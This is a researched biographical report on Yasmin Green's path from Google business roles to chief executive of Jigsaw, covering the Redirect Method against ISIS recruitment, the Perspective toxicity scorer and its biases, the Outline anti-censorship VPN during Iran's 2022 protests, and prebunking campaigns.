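# Yasmin Green: career from Google business roles to chief executive of Jigsaw

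## Education, consulting and business roles at Google

Yasmin Green is the chief executive of Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds technology for social and political problems such as violent extremism, online abuse and censorship. Born in Iran and raised in Britain, she has spent most of her working life at Google, starting in business roles that covered partnership deals, regional operations and sales strategy. In 2010 or 2011 she joined Google Ideas, the small policy and technology group that later became Jigsaw, and she has worked there since. According to *Yasmin Green*, a biography from the Election Task Force, a US group that studies election crises, she was founder Jared Cohen's first hire and was head of research and development before becoming chief executive in July 2022.

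Much of the evidence for Green's early career comes from short speaker biographies published by conferences and institutes. Several share whole sentences, so Green or her employer presumably supplied the text. The biographies are decent evidence for her job titles and degrees, but they mostly omit dates.

### Degrees and first job

Green earned a first-class degree in economics at University College London and then a master's in management, which Aspen Institute Romania's *Yasmin Green* attributes jointly to the London School of Economics and the University of Chicago's business school. Two biographies from technology conferences, RightsCon's *Yasmin Green* and PopTech's *Yasmin Green*, list the same two degrees in almost the same words. Some online summaries instead give her a London master's and a separate Chicago MBA. The biographies do not support this, and the Aspen text, which at least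 one such summary cites for the MBA, does not mention one. People seldom leave a Chicago MBA off a professional biography, so the single joint master's is much more likely. Green also helped the economist Christian Dustmann and his co-authors with research for a 2005 article on immigration and the British labour market.

Before joining Google, Green worked as a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton. Her clients, according to RightsCon, were mainly oil and gas companies across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. None of the biographies gives dates for the job. Green was three years old in 1984, so she is unlikely to have finished two degrees much before 2003. If she joined Google in 2006, that leaves perhaps three years for consulting.

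PopTech and the Wilson Center's *Yasmin Green* also credit her with leading projects in Iran, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria. Neither identifies her employer for these projects, so some may date from her consulting years and others from her time at Google.

### Business posts at Google

Green is usually said to have joined Google in 2006, and the indirect evidence is roughly consistent with that date. MIT Technology Review's *Yasmin Green*, a biography for a 2024 event, says she has been at the company for seventeen years, which suggests she joined in 2006 or 2007. TechStuff's *The Story*, a podcast interview from June 2025, puts her arrival "almost two decades ago".

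Green held at least three posts before joining Google Ideas. According to the University of Michigan Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Yasmin Green*, she negotiated deals for syndication partnerships, headed operations for Sub-Saharan Africa, and led sales strategy for Southern Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Syndication at Google generally means that another company puts Google's search box or adverts on its own website and the two share the revenue. The negotiator settles the split, the contract length and the rules for where the adverts may appear. Operations is a looser term, but a regional operations manager keeps the business running day to day by handling budgets, staffing, internal processes and the many things that head office designed for larger markets and do not quite work in smaller ones.

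People who work in sales strategy and operations study a region's sales figures, work out which customers and products deserve the sales teams' time, and set targets and plans to match. They do little selling themselves. Google recently advertised a job of this kind on a team that promotes its advertising products across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The role required six years in management consulting, sales operations, business strategy or corporate advice. Applicants were also expected to be able to draw conclusions from data and to influence colleagues over whom they had no formal authority. The advertisement is only a rough guide to Green's job in the late 2000s, but it shows why a former consultant would have suited the work.

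The order of the posts is partly guesswork. Green told TechStuff that she was in Paris, managing strategy and operations for the sales teams, when the New York offer came, so the sales post was the last. The Michigan list would then be chronological, with syndication first and Africa second. That order is plausible, but PopTech and the Wilson Center name the sales post before the African one, and no biography gives a year for any of them. If the Michigan order is right, accounts that say she joined Google in 2006 as head of sales strategy have merged two or three jobs.

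### Google Ideas and the move to New York

Google Ideas began in 2010, when Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, picked 28-year-old Jared Cohen to lead it. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, later described it as a "think / do tank". Cohen had spent four years on the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which gives the secretary of state longer-range advice. Weintraub (2010), in *Google to open ‘Google Ideas’ global technology think tank*, reported that the department hired him at 24, when Condoleezza Rice was secretary of state. He stayed on under Hillary Clinton and became known for a request he made during the 2009 Iranian election protests, when he asked his friend Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, to postpone maintenance that would have taken the service offline.

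Schmidt already knew Cohen, who had led delegations of technology executives abroad for the State Department. According to Larson, in *Cohen to Leave Department of State to Join Google*, Schmidt had travelled on them. The two men also thought alike, and within weeks of Cohen's arrival they published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on how connected citizens were changing their relations with governments. Weintraub (2010), in *Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt co-author Foreign Affairs piece*, took the joint byline as a sign that Google was thinking about its own place in world politics. Schmidt probably chose Cohen mainly because they shared interests and he already knew him from the delegations.

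*Jared Cohen starts Google Ideas* (Weintraub, 2010) reprints part of an interview in which Cohen argued that a company could do things the government could not. He said the State Department did not have a couple of hundred engineers who could build things, struggled to recruit talented young people, and was itself a liability when it got involved in some subjects. He modelled Google Ideas on Policy Planning. It would gather people from government, business and elsewhere around one problem at a time, ranging from counterterrorism and nuclear proliferation to economic development. He added that he did not intend to pool all of Google's resources to tackle the world's problems.

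By December 2010 Google had published a definition of Google Ideas, which Weintraub (2010) quoted at length in *Google Ideas is ramping up its New York presence*. Google's premise was that many global problems had persisted despite the experts and money devoted to them, and that communications technology could help with some while giving hostile groups new means. The definition placed Google Ideas inside the Business Operations and Strategy Group, a corporate team whose purpose was to help the company grow. This was an odd place for a unit with diplomatic ambitions, though it makes the recruitment of someone from sales strategy less surprising.

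Green says she was working in Paris when she was asked whether she wanted to move to New York and help start Jigsaw, which was then called Google Ideas. Her first title there was Principal. RightsCon describes the job as driving the group's strategy and operations, much the same function as in Paris, and overseeing its work on counter-radicalisation and on weak and failed states.

Accounts differ on when Green joined Google Ideas. Some say Cohen selected her in 2010, but in June 2025 she told TechStuff that she had come to New York fourteen years earlier, which means 2011. The job advertisements support the later year, at least for the move. On 28 December 2010 Weintraub found Google still looking for an Associate and a Principal for Google Ideas in New York, and Green later held the title of Principal. She may have filled that vacancy. Both dates could also be right, if Cohen chose her in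 the last months of 2010 and she moved in the new year. Cohen had only started in September, so the two versions differ by only a few months.

Green traces her reasons for wanting the work to Iran. Her family left the country for London in 1984, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Woman Battling Hate Speech, Censorship, and Extremism Online (and Off)* (2017). In MIT Technology Review's *Terrible people have learned to exploit the internet* (2018), she recalled going back at nineteen, being astounded by the censorship, and feeling drawn to a company that tried to make information available to everyone. She gave TechStuff a warier reason, saying that religious extremists had taken over the country of her birth and that she doubted the technology industry's assumption that the internet would simply democratise societies.

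### The State Department criticism

Cohen's background made some observers suspicious of Google Ideas from the start. The earliest objection, in *Google's Foreign Policy* (2010) from the Washington think tank NDN, was fairly mild. The paper compared the *Foreign Affairs* essay with Clinton's speech on internet freedom that January, which Cohen had helped write, and found the same arguments and many of the same examples. It argued that Cohen and Google's chief executive were, in effect, recommending a policy the US government already had, and had not explored the more interesting question of how an information company should behave in world politics.

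Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, went much further, telling Democracy Now!, a US news programme, that Schmidt had built a "mini State Department" inside Google and put Cohen in charge of it. In a 2014 *Newsweek* article, summarised in *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'* (Reisinger, 2016), Assange accused the unit of intervening in foreign affairs at a level normally reserved for states and suggested the title "director of regime change" for Cohen. Schmidt told ABC News that Assange was "paranoid about things". He denied that Google had worked with the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, and pointed out that the company now encrypted its data. His reply addressed surveillance but left the accusation about foreign policy largely unanswered.

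The best evidence for the critics is a July 2012 email made public with Clinton's correspondence. In it, Cohen told Deputy Secretary of State Bill Burns and two of Clinton's advisers that his team was about to launch a tool to map defections from the Syrian government. The Washington Examiner (2016) printed the main passages. Cohen believed the map would encourage more officials to defect and give the opposition confidence. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, would take over the tool and broadcast its findings into Syria. Cohen asked the officials to keep the plan to themselves and to tell him if he had overlooked anything. One of them, Jake Sullivan, forwarded it to Clinton as "a pretty cool idea". The exchange shows that Google Ideas wanted to affect the course of a foreign war and kept senior officials informed, but nothing in it suggests that the officials had asked for the tool. Green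 was on Cohen's staff by then, but the printed passages mention no one else at Google, and the critics targeted Cohen and Schmidt rather than her.

WikiLeaks also published emails from Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas, that make the picture less clear. The Algemeiner's *Wikileaks Global Intelligence Files, Israel Day 18* quotes one from February 2011, in which a Stratfor executive remarked that Google had not made clear whether Cohen was travelling with the government's approval or on his own account. The Lebanese paper *Al-Akhbar*, in a passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *Jared Cohen*, read the emails as evidence that Google executives suspected him of coordinating with the White House and cut some of his trips short because they thought the risks too great. This is secondhand gossip and deserves little weight. If there is any truth in it, Google's managers were more nervous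 observers of Cohen's diplomacy than partners in it.

Critics were still making the complaint in 2017, when Carr (2017) profiled Cohen for the magazine *Fast Company* in *The Other Jared*. In the Spanish version, La Nación's *Una startup contra el terrorismo*, critics see the unit as a privatised State Department. Cohen answers the charge there more directly than Schmidt had. He insisted that Jigsaw did not do what governments asked of it, though it would work with the White House where their values coincided. His colleague Scott Carpenter added that since Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, the parent company had not always seen itself as American, but as global. A critic could accept that governments did not direct Jigsaw and still object that a company had taken up foreign policy on its own initiative.

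### From Google to Alphabet and back

Schmidt announced on 16 February 2016 that Google Ideas would become Jigsaw. The unit, quoted by beSpacific, explained that the name stood for the world as a puzzle that many people have to solve together. The group was now called a "technology incubator", meaning that it would build products as well as study problems, though it had already been building some. Reisinger mentions a tool to protect passwords from hackers and another that helped journalists research corrupt officials.

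Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, so some accounts say the unit that became Jigsaw left Google that year. MediaPost's *Google Ideas Rebrands As Jigsaw* links the unit's transfer to Alphabet with the February 2016 announcement and adds that Jigsaw would not become a separate Alphabet company for the time being. Google took the unit back in February 2020. Jigsaw now describes itself as an incubator within Google, a phrase also used in Bloomberg CityLab's recent biography, *Yasmin Green*.

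Green held a post at Google Ideas that the Wilson Center calls head of strategy and operations. At Jigsaw, its successor, she became director of research and development.

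## Extremism and online abuse: research at Google Ideas and Jigsaw

Green had moved from strategy to research by 7 September 2016. She spoke in Washington that day as Jigsaw's head of research and development, according to the Brookings Institution transcript *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016). "Head" and "director" seem to be titles for the same post. She probably changed roles when Google Ideas became Jigsaw that February, or soon after. The work had started earlier. Green told the audience that she and her team had spent a year looking for a way to use the internet against recruitment by Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria.

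### Interviews before products

Green interviews the people involved in a problem, including those who cause it, before her team designs a product. In 2017 she told MIT Technology Review that it would be a travesty if large companies developed this sort of technology from windowless offices in Silicon Valley, and she agreed with the interviewer that her team were in some ways anthropologists. She has also interviewed makers of false news, but the work on extremism shows more clearly how interviews influenced a product.

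An early project was Against Violent Extremism, an online network of former violent extremists and survivors of terrorism. The Wilson Center credits Green with leading the coalition that launched it in 2012. Some accounts give 2011, probably because Google Ideas held a conference of former extremists in Dublin that June. A later biography from the Carnegie Endowment credits her with "seeding" the network, a safer description because several organisations built it. Through this work she met Ross Frenett, who later co-founded Moonshot CVE, the London company that became Jigsaw's main partner on extremism.

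Green went to northern Iraq to meet defectors for the ISIS project, and in Britain she met girls who had tried to join the group. In her 2018 TED talk, *How technology can fight extremism and online harassment*, she described a 23-year-old in a makeshift Iraqi prison who had trained as a suicide bomber. She asked whether he would still have left home if he had known how ISIS behaved. He said yes, because by the day he left he was no longer taking in anything that contradicted his beliefs, but six months earlier it would probably have changed his mind. Green concluded that her team had to reach people while they were sympathetic but still undecided. She also gave up on shock tactics. According to Hackett (2017), in *How Google Plans to Counter ISIS Recruitment*, she compared videos of beheadings to the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, which she had ignored when she smoked.

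Interviews like these are more useful for producing ideas than for testing them. A prisoner has good reasons to say that ISIS misled him, and few people accurately remember how open-minded they were six months before a big decision. The interviews are more reliable on practical matters the Redirect Method needed to know about, such as what a recruit typed into a search engine and which sources he trusted.

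### How the Redirect Method worked

The Redirect Method shows adverts to people who search for extremist material and sends those who click to videos that answer the extremists' claims. It leaves the ordinary search results unchanged. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine* dates the pilot to January–March 2016 and says it ran on AdWords, Google's system in which advertisers bid to appear beside the results for words they choose.

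Choosing the keywords was the hard part, because most people who search for ISIS are only following the news. Outside researchers, among them the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, studied the group's recruiting themes and vocabulary. In one of the interviews, a girl who had tried to join at sixteen told Green that she assumed the opposite of whatever the BBC reported, so the team targeted searches for ISIS's own media outlets, such as Al-Furqan. It also targeted supporters' slogans, including one that means "enduring and expanding". Arabic searches were easier to sort, because opponents call the group Daesh, which is derogatory, while sympathisers say al-Dawla, "the state". The Monitor reported more than 1,000 keywords. The Intercept's *Google Program to Deradicalize Jihadis Will Be Used for Right-Wing American Extremists* (2016) gives the number as 1,700.

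Someone who searched for one of these terms might see a text advert above the results. The campaign also ran image adverts on other websites and video adverts before YouTube clips. Moonshot wrote the English adverts and Quantum Communications the Arabic ones, 95 in all. Frenett told the Brookings audience that the adverts had to intrigue a sympathiser enough to click, without being mistaken for ISIS material. A few viewers still asked under one video whether they were watching an advert for ISIS. Frenett's staff copied the adverts that worked and shut down the ones that did not. Click rates ranged from below 1% to above 10%.

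The adverts led to YouTube playlists with 116 videos by more than 83 creators. New Tactics' *The Redirect Method* describes five playlists in each language, one for each of the themes ISIS used to recruit. Nearly all the videos already existed. Some came from clerics and defectors, others from people living under ISIS, including a woman who had secretly filmed her life in Raqqa. Moonshot made only trailers for the English campaign. It spent the rest of its time ranking videos and arranging them into a sequence, which Frenett found surprisingly difficult because their makers had never meant them to go together. Green noticed that some of the most engaging videos were of rather poor quality.

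PopTech credits Green with launching the method based on her own interviews. That is fair, since she led the team and did some of the fieldwork, but the researchers supplied much of the knowledge behind the keywords, and Moonshot and Quantum wrote the adverts.

Richard Stengel, then an under secretary at the State Department, sat beside Green at Brookings and said that his department had been talking to Jigsaw almost throughout, "even before Jigsaw existed". Green agreed. The pilot was privately funded, however, and she described it as a matter of access to information, using videos and advertising tools open to anyone. This is a reasonable defence of the technique, but it leaves open who decides which beliefs warrant a counter-argument. That was easy enough to settle with ISIS and would be harder with the American far right, the next target. Frenett admitted that the politics of that worried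 him and said Moonshot would target only violent groups.

### What the clicks showed

Jigsaw's main result was that, in eight weeks, the pilot reached 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video. The mistaken idea that these figures cover a year probably comes from Green's remark that half a million minutes equals a year of uninterrupted viewing (it is about 347 days). In her TED talk, she also gave the period as eight weeks and rounded the audience to "over 300,000".

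The total averages about a minute and a half per person. Most of the 320,000 probably watched something, because if only one in ten had, those viewers would have averaged more than 15 minutes each. Jigsaw also reported that its adverts did three to four times as well as a normal campaign, and that people who clicked spent more than twice as long on the most effective playlists as the estimated average for YouTube. The playlist comparison is flattering because it measures Jigsaw's best playlists against an average for the whole site.

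None of this shows that anyone abandoned extremism. The adverts worked best when they looked as though they might lead to ISIS content, so people may have clicked only because they wanted that content. Frenett said that people who gave the videos a thumbs-down often watched to the end and went on to the next one. He took this as a sign of engagement, but they could equally have kept watching because they enjoyed being annoyed. Most importantly, Jigsaw had no comparison group of similar people who saw no adverts. Green acknowledged that her team could not measure how many people had changed their minds about going to Syria.

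Frenett promised that a second phase, in North America, would compare targeted groups with similar groups left alone. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the best-known evaluation of the American work. VOX-Pol's *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism* says the evaluation found that the campaign "showed promise". According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), adverts against jihadist content had a click rate of 3.2%, exactly the average for online advertising, and those against far-right content had a rate of 2.2%. Viewers stayed for an average of 10 to 59 seconds. RAND could not show any change in beliefs or behaviour.

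In On the Media's *Redirecting Extremism's Recruits*, a guest who had worked on the campaigns said that people in a small sample tended to engage less with ISIS material afterwards, though he declined to call the method a silver bullet. In *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) gathered evaluations of 25 similar campaigns that had run or were meant to run in public, and found limited evidence that such campaigns work.

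The method spread anyway. Moonshot's entry in a European Union collection of anti-extremism practices, the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023), reports campaigns in more than 39 countries and 24 languages, which now also target disinformation and violent misogyny. YouTube added a version to its own search and said it would measure success by how much people engaged with the content, which would not have answered the question Green left open in 2016.

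### Perspective and the meaning of a score

In February 2017 Jigsaw released Perspective, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw developed it with Google's Counter Abuse team, Wikipedia and newspapers including *The New York Times*. Green directed research at Jigsaw and argued for the project in public, but colleagues such as Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering and product there, did the engineering. Green told MIT Technology Review that year that she was interested in breaking toxicity down into insults, threats, obscene language and attacks on identity, since different communities object to different things. Perspective scores each of these separately.

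For Perspective, human raters read comments and mark the toxic ones, and engineers train a machine-learning model to predict how the raters would judge comments they have not seen. A website sends Perspective each new comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. The publisher can then hide the comment, send it to a moderator or warn its author before it appears. As an example, Green said the model had to learn the difference between "Break a leg at TED!" and a threat to break her legs there.

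Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the raters worked to a looser standard and could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful, because they cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media feeds after toxic posts were removed, so the abuse keeps at least some readers there longer.

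A comment that scores 0.8 is more likely, by the model's estimate, to be called toxic by raters than one that scores 0.6, but it isn't necessarily worse. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If the estimates were perfectly accurate, four in five comments scoring 0.8 in that collection would be toxic. At a newspaper where one comment in twenty is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. A score of 0.8 multiplies them by four, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. If the newspaper hid every comment scoring 0.8, it would hide nearly five harmless ones for each toxic one, so it makes much more sense to send them to a moderator.

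*The New York Times* used Perspective to help its moderators, and Green said in 2018 that the newspaper had gone from allowing comments on 10% of its articles to 30%. Perspective could make mistakes and still be useful if it saved moderators enough reading to let them open more articles to comments.

### Bias and censorship

Within months of the release, the technology site Engadget found that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) cites an unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw, who explained that words for minorities often appeared alongside abuse in the training comments, so the model treated the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw officially replied that Perspective was at an early stage and would "naturally improve over time".

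Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing the same words to the training data, published its own tests for bias and later ran a public competition on the problem, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as rare openness for a commercial provider. They cite later research in which Perspective still disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs that gay and transgender people had reclaimed. Another study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

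Perspective is open to the objection that it aids censorship, because a tool that makes rude comments easier to find also makes them easier to remove. A publisher can set the threshold low enough to hide heated political argument, and readers may never know. Green answered that harassment silences people too, and that many sites had closed their comment sections because they could not cope. She was right about this, and a moderator who reads the flagged comments can correct the worst mistakes. Automatic removal is much harder to defend, because when the errors fall mostly on people who already attract abuse, the tool can exclude the people it was meant to keep in the conversation.

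### From comments to language models

AI developers also used Perspective to test large language models, which learn to write from huge quantities of text and can produce abuse. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built a test called RealToxicityPrompts, which gives a model the first half of a sentence to continue. Perspective then scores the results. Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used the test.

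Developers also ran training text through Perspective and discarded what it flagged. Vasserman warned that this was easy to overdo, because a model trained without harmless sentences about gay people or Muslims may come to treat the words for those groups as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues identify a worse problem, which arises when Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect. A model trained on the remaining text will learn less of that dialect, and testing the model with Perspective will not reveal the loss.

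Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling users. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A difference between a new model's score and an older published one might therefore have come from the update to Perspective rather than from the models.

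Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had begun to ask what good comments looked like as well as bad ones. Jigsaw then developed experimental "bridging attributes", which score comments for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories. Publishers can use the scores to move thoughtful comments up the page instead of only removing abusive ones. This avoids some of the concerns about censorship, but a curiosity score only predicts how people would label a comment and does not show that it made anyone else curious.

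### Closure

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: AI has advanced enough that fewer people need a separate tool for toxicity, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Green was chief executive when the decision was made, but the unsigned notice does not describe her part in it.

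The first reason is plausible for publishers, who can now use a general-purpose language model to assess comments. Researchers, however, need to repeat old measurements as well as make new ones. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check those findings by rerunning its scores. Nor will anyone be able to trace its biases to their source, because Jigsaw never fully documented who the raters were or how they worked. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

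Hartmann and colleagues have preserved what they could by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the old versions of the model and the instructions it gave raters.

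## Chief executive of Jigsaw since 2022

Green became chief executive in July 2022. Goldman Sachs announced that it had hired Jared Cohen the same month, on 12 July according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Names Google Vet Jared Cohen to Innovation Post*. Banking Dive reported that Cohen would run a new Office of Applied Innovation with George Lee, a Goldman executive, and look for business opportunities in shifting markets and geopolitics. Green was an obvious successor to Cohen because she had led research for about six years and had been at the unit almost from the start. Two months after she took over, protests broke out in Iran, and demand there for one of Jigsaw's tools rose sharply.

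### Outline and the Iranian protests

The tool was Outline, free software for running a virtual private network (VPN). Someone, often a digital rights organisation, installs it on a server abroad and hands out access keys. A user's phone encrypts its traffic and sends it to that server, which fetches the blocked website and passes it back. The censor can see a connection to an unfamiliar server but not which site the user is reading. Jigsaw designed Outline's traffic to be harder to recognise than an ordinary VPN's. The servers also belong to many people, so a government that blocks one leaves the rest working. Axios' *Iran protests spark wider adoption of anti-censorship tools* (2022) gives Jigsaw's figure of about 39,000 Outline networks worldwide.

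The protests followed the death in police custody of Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old arrested under Iran's headscarf law. The government blocked WhatsApp and Instagram, and Iranians turned to VPNs. Vinicius Fortuna, Jigsaw's lead engineer for internet freedom, said that Outline's daily Android users in Iran rose by 1,500% that autumn. His figure appears in Government Technology's *New Google Tool Confronts Authoritarian Internet Censorship*, a reprint from MIT Technology Review. nthLink, a separate app built on Outline, grew from 40,000 daily users to nearly a million at its peak. But a VPN review site told Axios that demand for all VPNs had risen by more than 3,000%, so Outline's growth is weak evidence that it worked better than its rivals.

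A VPN also needs a working internet connection. OONI's *Technical multi-stakeholder report on Internet shutdowns*, which draws on several sets of network measurements, found that Iran cut off three major mobile networks from 4 p.m. to midnight every day from 21 September to 3 October, and again on three days later that month. Outline could not help people on those networks during the cuts. Jigsaw's *Protecting Free Speech for Tens of Millions Around the World* introduces Outline with Iran's internet blackout of 2019, during which security forces killed more than 300 civilians. That is a slightly odd example, because Outline would have been of little use in a complete blackout.

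When the networks were running, the government tried to block VPNs. In NPR's *How the tech savvy keep protests alive even after Iran shut down* (2022), Mahsa Alimardani, who researches internet freedom in Iran, said she believed the authorities were using automated deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines passing data for patterns typical of a VPN. Doing this across a whole country also slows everyone else's connection. At times the government blocked Outline and the apps that relied on it. Jigsaw published new code to get round each block, but the makers of those apps then had to rework their own products, and a wave of protest may be over before they finish. nthLink's head of engineering said the work could take up to a few weeks.

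Green said in Tech Brew's *How Google's new tool helps apps dodge government censorship* (2023) that Jigsaw's next release, a software development kit, came partly from "not being ready for the Iran protests". The kit is a library of Outline's components that other developers can build into their own apps. People can read a news app that contains the code without installing a VPN or remembering to switch one on. When a government finds a new way to block the traffic, developers can fix the shared code once and each app maker can take the update. Balatarin, a Persian discussion site that Iran has blocked since the site's early months, was among the first to plan to use the kit.

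Users must still get the updated app, which is hardest during a crackdown. A censor who learns to recognise the shared code in one app may also be able to recognise it in others. Roya Ensafi, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whose team works with Jigsaw on measuring censorship, called the kit "a step in the right direction". Green did not expect a permanent solution either. In *Pre-bunking, micro-dosing and liberating* (Toosi, 2023), an interview for POLITICO, she said that whenever a tool becomes popular in a repressive country, the government turns its technology and attention to blocking it.

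Jigsaw says that more than 30 million people worldwide now use Outline each month, but its count does not separate people whose governments censor the internet from those who just wanted a free VPN. In January 2026 Jigsaw began handing the project to a new non-profit, the Outline Foundation. Fortuna explained in *Announcing the Outline Foundation* that Outline needed an independent home to remain neutral. This is sensible, since activists may reasonably hesitate to depend on one American company. The drawback is that Outline now needs donors, and the foundation complains on its fundraising page that less than 1% of global giving goes to freedom and democracy.

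### Prebunking

Jigsaw's main work on disinformation in Green's first year as chief executive was prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation before they encounter it. Green told Toosi that a campaign first tells people that someone is likely to try to manipulate them, then shows them a small dose of the technique or story, and finally refutes it. She compared the result to "mental antibodies", because viewers have already seen a weak version before they encounter the real one.

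Her example was a campaign about refugees from Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Jigsaw asked experts, officials and civil society groups what propaganda to expect. One answer was that propagandists would turn people against the refugees. Jigsaw and its partners made short videos about such scapegoating and placed them on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter. If these conversations began soon after the invasion, as Green's account suggests, the work started while Cohen was still in charge.

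Green said that tests had found a "significant uplift" in people's ability to spot scapegoating, but she gave no figure and did not describe the tests. The measure is still better than anything the Redirect Method's pilot had, since researchers can quiz people who have seen a video and compare them with people who have not. But the video teaches viewers to recognise scapegoating, and it is harder to do so weeks later in an angry post from a friend, and harder still to decide not to share the post. A good test would also check whether viewers had become suspicious of honest arguments about refugee policy.

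Green also told Toosi that behavioural scientists broadly agreed that such methods could protect people, and she expected advances in AI to help the campaigns spread. Prebunking can begin before a false claim appears, while fact-checking can only begin afterwards. However, prebunking campaigns must either predict the claim correctly or teach people to recognise a manipulation technique common enough to appear in many false claims.

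### The cuts of 2023

Alphabet announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Early in February, *Forbes* reported, citing former employees, that Jigsaw had lost between a third and a half of its roughly 50 people, which would have left between 25 and 33. PYMNTS also reported a cut of "at least a third". The laid-off workers called the remaining team a "skeleton crew". They were hardly neutral, but in a group of 50 most people would know roughly how many colleagues had left. Google disclosed no numbers and gave the employees no reason. There seems to be no public figure for the unit's size since then.

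Green confirmed to TechStuff in 2025 that Jigsaw brings in no revenue. This frees her from having to choose projects that will sell, but it also makes the unit easy to cut when Google wants to save money, because no income would be lost. When the interviewer asked how Jigsaw coped with cuts and buyouts at Google and with raising matters that Google might prefer to leave alone, she answered only the second part of the question.

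### Remit and independence

Green looks for projects that Google and the other large technology companies are not yet doing, which she considers Jigsaw's "highest and best use". Extremism qualified when she started, because hardly anyone then thought the internet had much to do with why people joined jihadist groups. By 2025 she considered the field crowded, with regulators and company teams working on it. This approach also limits how long Jigsaw works on a problem. Green told TechStuff that running many more online town halls like the one in Bowling Green, Kentucky, would be a poor use of the unit, and that she expected other organisations to turn them into a business.

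Jigsaw almost certainly does not oversee cybersecurity and content moderation across Google's platforms, although some online summaries of Green's career say it does. Green described moderation as the job of "massive" trust and safety operations elsewhere in the company, which check enormous quantities of material for problems such as scams and child abuse imagery. A unit of 50 people could not supervise that, let alone one of 30. The mistake may come from Perspective, a tool that publishers can use, which led PYMNTS to call Jigsaw a unit that builds content moderation tools.

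Green said that having its own brand helped Jigsaw raise awkward subjects inside Google, because Google took the credit for successful projects and was not too bothered by failures. She thought the company gained in the long run from having a group that looked for what might go wrong. Her account explains why Google tolerates experiments, but an experiment that fails quietly is much easier to tolerate than public criticism of a profitable product.

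One of her answers in 2023 came close to defending such a product. Toosi asked which myth about companies like Google she would like to end, and Green chose the idea that recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers and radicalise them. She said it may once have been true, but companies had since retrained the systems. She may have been right, but she also acknowledged that outside researchers still needed more access to check, so her audience had to take a Google executive's word about systems like YouTube's.

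When TechStuff asked whether working near governments created a conflict of interest while US authorities were pursuing Google in court, Green replied that Jigsaw had no commercial relationship with the local government in Kentucky. A local organisation, Innovation Engine, had carried out the project there. She added that Jigsaw had always been "around governments" but had never partnered with one directly. This seems to conflict with her statement to Toosi that "some government agencies" had helped to design the videos about Ukraine, unless she meant only formal partnerships or only the Kentucky project. The *Washington Post* had also reported in October 2022 that Google and other companies were trying to help Iranian protesters after encouragement from the US government, which had loosened its sanctions rules to allow this.

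Google plainly benefited from the Kentucky project, even without a contract. The project ran on Google's own AI models, and Google later invited the county's leader to speak to other local officials at its developer conference. Nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly.

### From open societies to agency

Under Green, Jigsaw changed its description of its purpose between the summer of 2023 and June 2025. In the Election Task Force's biography, written after her promotion, the unit addresses "threats to open societies", including extremism, censorship, harassment and misinformation. PYMNTS quoted the same phrase from Jigsaw in early 2023, and Toosi used it in her first question that summer. In June 2025 Green told TechStuff that Jigsaw built technology to give people "voice and choice in the world around them". Jigsaw now says on its website that it wants to give people "greater agency",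 and Bloomberg CityLab's biography uses almost the same sentence.

The fullest explanation is in Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era*, which is undated but places the Kentucky project "earlier this year", meaning 2025. It argues that many people feel cut off from the decisions and systems that affect their lives. Jigsaw calls the gap between wanting to shape the world and being able to do so a deficit in "structural agency". Someone who can vote but doesn't know how to influence a planning decision would have this deficit. Jigsaw believes that AI could narrow the gap.

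Green told TechStuff that her promotion had coincided with the arrival of conversational AI, and that technology companies were releasing products faster, while the near-term gains were clearer than any long-term harm. She said she had become more interested in what would happen if the technology worked well, because people would not automatically get a say in how it affected them.

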